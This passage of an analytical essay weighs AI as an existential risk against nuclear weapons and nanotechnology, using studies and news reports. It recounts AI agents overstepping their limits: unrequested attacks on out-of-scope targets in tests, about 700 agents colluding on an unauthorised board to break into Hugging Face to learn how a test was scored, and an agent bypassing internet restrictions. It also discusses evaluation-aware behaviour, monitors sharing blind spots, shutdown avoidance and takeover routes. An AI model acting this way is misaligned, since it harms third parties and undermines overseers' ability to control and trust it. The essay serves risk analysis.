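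The second explanation fits better. In 1986, or even 2002, a reader could reasonably have expected assemblers within a few decades. Forty years after Drexler's book there are none, and people who compile lists of existential risks tend to lose interest in a danger that gets no closer. Their attention has also moved to technologies that are advancing faster. Mirror bacteria, for example, resemble the artificial "bacteria" that Drexler described in 1986, but biologists have a much clearer idea of how to make them.

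Research politics probably contributed to scientists' silence about grey goo. In an introduction to a later edition of his book, Drexler wrote that molecular manufacturing became a "taboo subject" in the United States for a decade because of a public misconception that began with a misreading of the original. Smalley had openly worried that frightening stories would make the field lose public support. Scientists who wanted money for better materials had good reason to avoid the subject, so some of the silence may reflect caution about funding more than confidence that the danger was unreal. Drexler also had an interest in this account, since it blames politics, rather than possible flaws in his ideas, for the fact that few researchers pursued them.

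It is reasonable to stop counting a technology as a danger if it has failed to arrive, but not to stop monitoring it. The people who maintain an indicator could decide in advance which results would make them reconsider. One such result would be a machine that mechanically built a complex three-dimensional object from thousands of strongly bonded atoms. A machine that built a working copy of its own tool would be far more important, because it would be the first step towards machines that could multiply.

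## Does AI meet the conditions

Unlike molecular nanotechnology, AI already exists, so people can check parts of the argument about it against events. It is already a risk factor, for instance in nuclear early-warning systems. The stronger claim is that AI could cause a catastrophe directly. In September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill everyone within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described two broad paths that experts fear. People could turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it.

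Both paths fit the same argument:

1. Developers will build AI systems able to defeat human control.
2. Some of these systems will act against human interests, or people will use them to do so.
3. People will fail to stop them.
4. The result will be permanent.

Only the loss-of-control path depends on the first premise. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs a system that knows about weapons and does what its user asks.

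### Building a system that people can't control

The best support for the first premise is that developers are trying to automate AI research. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". If this happened quickly, people might face a system far more capable than themselves before they had learned to control the previous one.

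In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, published a paper on this possibility. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), they reported that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. That date depends on recent trends continuing. Even if it is right, automating long projects wouldn't guarantee an explosion. If AI did nine-tenths of the work of AI research instantly, but the remaining tenth, such as waiting for experiments to finish, took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster until someone shortened that last tenth.

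The evidence so far is mixed. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This suggests that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging what counts as a good answer, although two cases are weak evidence.

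Sceptics doubt that current methods will produce AI capable enough to pose an existential risk. In July 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argued that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023, and that many AI researchers didn't expect systems trained to predict the next word to match general human intelligence. The claim about slower improvement is out of date, since fourteen months later OpenAI had a model it considered so capable at hacking that it restricted access to those abilities. Whether next-word prediction can lead to general human intelligence is still an open question, because rising test scores can't show where a method will stop improving.

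A better objection is that intelligence alone doesn't give a system power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how safeguards could fail, points out that a system may excel at mathematics or programming but have little influence outside the setting where people use it. The paper also considers how freely a system can act without approval, what tools and infrastructure it can reach, how long it can keep operating, and how well it plans. People decide much of this when they deploy a system, so the first premise is partly a prediction about what companies and governments will connect AI to.

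### Systems and people that would do harm

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) explains the two ideas behind most arguments that an advanced system might turn against people. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so a very intelligent system needn't have decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding being turned off. Two examples show how a system could be dangerous without being hostile to people. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might stop it and it can use their atoms. In another, which Kasirzadeh traces to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, a system takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for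 proving a mathematical theorem.

Both examples assume a system that pursues one goal without limit. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that more resources or continued operation could be useful to a system, but say this depends on its design and the constraints around it. It doesn't follow that every capable system will seek power. Today's systems mostly do what people ask, which is evidence against the most extreme version of the argument.

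AI models don't always stay within their assigned tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with the company's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

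In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

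This incident is good evidence for part of the second premise. The agents did something harmful and unauthorised while pursuing an ordinary goal, much as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, and they did it together. However, OpenAI had set them a hacking task, so the incident is weaker evidence about systems doing other kinds of work. The agents also broke into a company's computers only to learn about a test, which is very far from trying to take over a country.

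For misuse, the second premise doesn't depend on a theory about machine goals, since some people already want to kill on a large scale. It is uncertain how much AI helps them. Chin wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet made a credible claim that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons. But AI could also help by teaching people known methods, including practical skills whose lack has held back groups such as Aum Shinrikyo.

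*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. They attempted tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus in a laboratory. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

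The trial gives reason to be less alarmed by how well AI models answer difficult biology questions on written tests. But so few people finished the sequence that the researchers couldn't have detected a modest effect on completion, and they used models from the middle of 2025. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. The tasks also stopped well short of making a dangerous germ, let alone one that could kill a tenth of humanity.

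Newer findings from the developers concern more capable users. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The uplift finding is compatible with the trial, because someone with a laboratory and trained staff may be able to use advice that a beginner can't.

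OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level in its framework, for cybersecurity. The version it released to the public refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI was assessing its own product, so its judgement needs outside checks, though apart from possible publicity, a company has little obvious reason to exaggerate a danger that forces it to restrict what it sells. Hacking ability at this level makes serious damage to power or communications more plausible. To kill hundreds of millions of people, the damage would have to last long enough to interrupt food, water and medicine across many countries, and no test has come close to showing that it would.

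### Stopping the system in time

People have so far caught the systems that misbehaved, but not always quickly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A faster or more destructive attack could have done its damage long before anyone knew who was responsible.

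Competition gives developers a reason to accept such risks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, expect competition to outweigh safety concerns unless governments intervene. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) they considered several courses the world could take, including light regulation like today's, one country taking control of AI development, and countries sabotaging one another's projects. They judged that every course carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe except building the means to halt dangerous AI work and using them when necessary.

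The best evidence on the other side is that companies have stopped work when something went wrong. On 20 September an agent OpenAI was training got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. These decisions were expensive for a company with strong competitors.

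This record is encouraging about present systems but is weaker evidence about future ones. People caught these agents partly because the agents left evidence of what they had done. A system that was better at avoiding detection would produce fewer recorded incidents, so a low count in a given year could mean that the safeguards were working or that they had failed completely.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that adding safeguards helps only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose three separate checks each catch 90% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three rely on the same monitoring software and it has a blind spot, the figure could be closer to one in ten. Nobody has measured how independent the leading companies' safeguards are, so the third premise is neither established nor refuted.

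### Killing everyone

The fourth premise sets the hardest test, and RAND examined the most demanding version of it. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND's researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Then they tried to find one. They didn't ask whether AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could. The team's leader, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

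RAND looked first at nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways AI could cause one: a government could give it a part in nuclear decisions, it could deceive the people who make them, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. Despite the article's title, RAND analysed scenarios and ran no war games. It thought some people would survive even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, because the fires would produce less material to block the Sun than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

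RAND found engineered disease harder to dismiss. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But a combination of germs could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, because AI would have to find them and then infect them or kill them some other way. RAND couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

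The third scenario was deliberately heating the planet. Ordinary carbon emissions wouldn't make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries or longer, and a few hundred million tonnes of them would be enough. RAND called this a true extinction threat that might refute its own hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute. Someone would have to run a vast chemical industry for years while hiding its purpose.

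RAND found that AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans: the objective of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. Progress towards them has been very uneven:

- Nobody has reported a deployed system that is trying to cause human extinction. An objective could come from a malicious person, though, or arise as a step towards some other goal.
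- AI controls some machinery. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted in 2024 that researchers had already linked a laboratory run by robots to language models to make new materials. That is a long way from controlling a chemical industry.
- Persuasion has advanced furthest. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.
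- AI still depends completely on people to run power stations, replace broken equipment and make computer chips. If it killed them too soon, it would shut itself down.

The last requirement is the strongest reason to doubt that AI could kill everyone in the near future. This reason weakens over a longer period, because companies are also trying to build robots that could do this work.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had no reason to assume a superintelligent system would choose one of three methods that human researchers had thought of. This objection is fair, but it makes the claim of extinction almost impossible to test. The group's better point is that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers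 killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the population. An AI system would likewise need only enough force to end resistance, and once in control it could take as long as it liked over anything else.

The Rotterdam example also shows what this account leaves out. The bombers were supporting an army that had already invaded, and the Dutch regained their independence five years later because other countries defeated Germany. If AI took control everywhere, no outside army would be left to defeat it, but a system that had conquered only one country would still have to deal with the others.

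Sienicki and Sienicki set a broader test than RAND. They consider three endpoints: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but can never regain meaningful influence over their future. They write the total risk as

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where E is any of the three endpoints, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding every endpoint if that catastrophe happens. They give no numbers, so suppose the catastrophe has a 5% chance and Q is 90%. The first part comes to 0.5%. If there is also a 1% chance that people gradually and permanently lose control without any catastrophe, the total is 1.5%. RAND examined only extinction, so in this example it would have missed the larger part of the risk.

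The two studies also seem to disagree about intent, but both can be right. RAND concluded that extinction wasn't plausible unless someone or something deliberately sought it, while Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophe doesn't require hostility or intent to harm. Extinction would mean eliminating every isolated community, which takes sustained effort, but people could lose control of their institutions through a series of convenient decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that evidence for an early step, such as an agent escaping its restrictions, isn't evidence for the whole route, and they consider the connection to a permanent outcome still speculative.

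### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of AI existential catastrophe, and the difference bears on whether anyone would see one coming. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

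She illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The world can't respond because of the combined effect of the earlier problems, none of which was existential on its own.

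The last step is the weak one. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without the human species dying out or losing its potential, but replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how fast COVID-19 spread from one region to the whole globe. That is evidence that a crisis could spread worldwide quickly, but not that it would be permanent. The world recovered from COVID-19, partly because the same connections let laboratories share the virus's genetic sequence within weeks. *Extinction of the human species* similarly argues that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

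A risk indicator is better suited to detecting the accumulative kind. It could track cyberattacks on power grids, unemployment due to automation, and trust in elections, much as financial regulators watch for strain in the banking system. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that would monitor different sectors and share what they find. But nobody knows the threshold at which ordinary trouble becomes unrecoverable, and many of these measurements would worsen for reasons unrelated to AI. Her diagram of an accumulative catastrophe also includes partial recoveries along the way, so an indicator might show improvement shortly before a collapse.

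An indicator could at most detect the preparations for a decisive catastrophe. Tests of hacking ability and reports of agents ignoring their limits give some evidence about the first two premises, but there might be no steady decline to measure before the event. An annual indicator could also be too slow. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026, as its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) records, and declared its first "Critical" one on 1 September. Both happened between two settings of the Doomsday Clock. For decisive catastrophes, Kasirzadeh recommends central control resembling nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and emergency plans.

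### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also doubted that extinction probabilities were fit to guide policy, make the fullest case against the whole argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, not as a new species. They put electricity and the internet in the same category, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial.

Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that the effects of AI will spread over decades, which gives people time to adjust. Before a new laboratory method transforms anything, it has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings around them. In high-stakes work, safety concerns slow adoption further. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals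 used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked good in development, but an outside study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that danger comes from power, which is different from intelligence. People today can do far more than their ancestors because they have better tools, not better brains, and AI is another such tool. AI may also have little room to outperform skilled people at some tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it wouldn't do much better than trained humans at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

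They also argue that companies could control AI as they already control dangerous machines, with audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and narrow permissions. The paperclip story, in which an AI follows an instruction too literally, requires someone to give enormous power to a system that had never proved itself in less important work. A system that literal would have failed at simple errands first. They would put the main defences against misuse outside the model, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud, while an email filter may be able to detect the fraud. They would rather make society resilient than restrict AI to a few companies, since a failure at one of those companies would then affect everyone.

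Some later evidence supports their account, which would lead us to expect adoption to grow faster than results. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of large companies were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37%.

The Hugging Face attack is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. Slow adoption protects hospitals and banks from untested systems, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. An intelligence explosion would also begin inside AI companies, which adopt their own products immediately. The most dangerous systems could therefore act before passing through any of the stages that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

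They could answer that OpenAI had failed to isolate the agents properly, which is an ordinary engineering mistake with a standard fix. That is plausible for this incident but less convincing as a general answer, because the fix depends on reliable testing, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass. Their prediction about persuasion also looks doubtful after the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, although giving a few pounds to charity is a much smaller sacrifice than helping a machine take power.

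Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly leaves out military AI, which they thought needed separate analysis, and this gap matters a great deal for a comparison with nuclear war. Armed forces buy tested equipment and follow rules, but in a war they may accept unreliable systems to avoid losing. The essay makes a strong case that civilian AI is likely to spread gradually and stay manageable, but it doesn't make a similar case about AI used by the people who already control nuclear weapons.

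### Beside nuclear weapons

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated harm | Destroyed two cities in 1945 | Break-ins and other harms, none close to that scale |
| Measurability | Outsiders can roughly count warheads and nuclear states | Tests measure abilities, with no agreed unit of danger |
| Ownership | Nine governments | Mostly private companies |
| Spread | Needs rare materials and conspicuous plants | Anyone can copy a published model, but training the most advanced ones takes huge data centres |
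| Benefits | Deterrence, for the states that have them | Research, medicine and everyday work for a very large number of people |

The clearest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is demonstrated harm. Nuclear weapons have destroyed cities, while the argument that AI could cause extinction relies partly on theories about machine goals. But RAND's study weakens the case for using this gap in evidence to dismiss extinction from AI, because nuclear war was the least plausible cause of extinction among the three scenarios it examined.

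The danger from AI is also much harder to measure than a nuclear arsenal. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but they admit that neither has an agreed scale. Without one, two governments couldn't verify a treaty that limited each side to a certain amount of danger from AI, as they could with a treaty that limited each side to 1,000 warheads.

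Private ownership weakens government control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recall that when Australia proposed in 2021 to make technology companies pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. The dispute ended in an agreement, but no arms manufacturer could have put similar pressure on the public. But companies answer to courts, regulators and customers, which a head of state with nuclear weapons often doesn't.

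AI differs only partly from nuclear weapons in how easily it spreads, which is the contrast people draw most often. Once a developer publishes a model, nobody can recall the copies. But the most advanced models come from very large data centers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the biggest one in operation draws about 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A data center that size is about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe systems. Such an agreement could work only while dangerous models still needed data centers this conspicuous.

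The benefits of AI also make it harder to restrict. Vermeer argues against shutting down AI development because people highly value its potential benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends measures that would help against a catastrophe whatever its cause, such as fewer nuclear weapons, controls on the most potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. These measures are sensible, but they would do little against an AI system that took control without killing many people.

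### How AI does on each condition

AI meets the harm condition, at least in theory. An engineered pandemic could kill more than a tenth of humanity whether a person or an AI system caused it, and a permanent loss of control over AI would be existential even if most people survived. The worst outcome from AI could therefore be worse than most nuclear wars, which would leave survivors able to rebuild.

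AI meets the route condition only in part. The misuse route is easier to complete, because a capable group could use AI to overcome the remaining difficulties in making a biological weapon, and the disease would then spread on its own. Nobody has shown that present models make the decisive difference. There is now some evidence for the early steps of the loss-of-control route, since agents have broken out of their assigned limits and worked together to attack a real company. There is almost none for the later steps, in which AI acquires physical power, operates without human maintainers and keeps control permanently. Still, nobody has found a step as implausible as those a strangelet disaster would require, and the route is much better supported than the one for nanotechnology, which stops at the first step.

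AI most clearly meets the third condition, contribution to total danger. Even if people keep control of AI, it can make nuclear war more likely, and Anthropic's own assessment suggests that it could already help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards failed. Losing control of AI would be a new danger. AI may also reduce some risks, for example by helping to develop vaccines or repair insecure software, and nobody has worked out the net effect. Even if AI reduced risk overall, governments would still have good reason to deal with its dangerous uses separately.

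Likelihood is the most uncertain of the four conditions. Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and most predate the systems of 2026. This year's events are a reason to reject the lowest estimates, but they don't support any particular number. Over the next twelve months, nuclear war is still the more credible way for a tenth of humanity to die, because the weapons are ready to launch and an AI takeover would require abilities that no system has shown. There is no reliable basis for ranking the two over the next few decades. The condition requires only that the danger be probable enough and near enough to compete for attention, and AI meets it. Its developers hope to automate their own research within two years, and they have already had to stop training their best models because they couldn't keep them within bounds.
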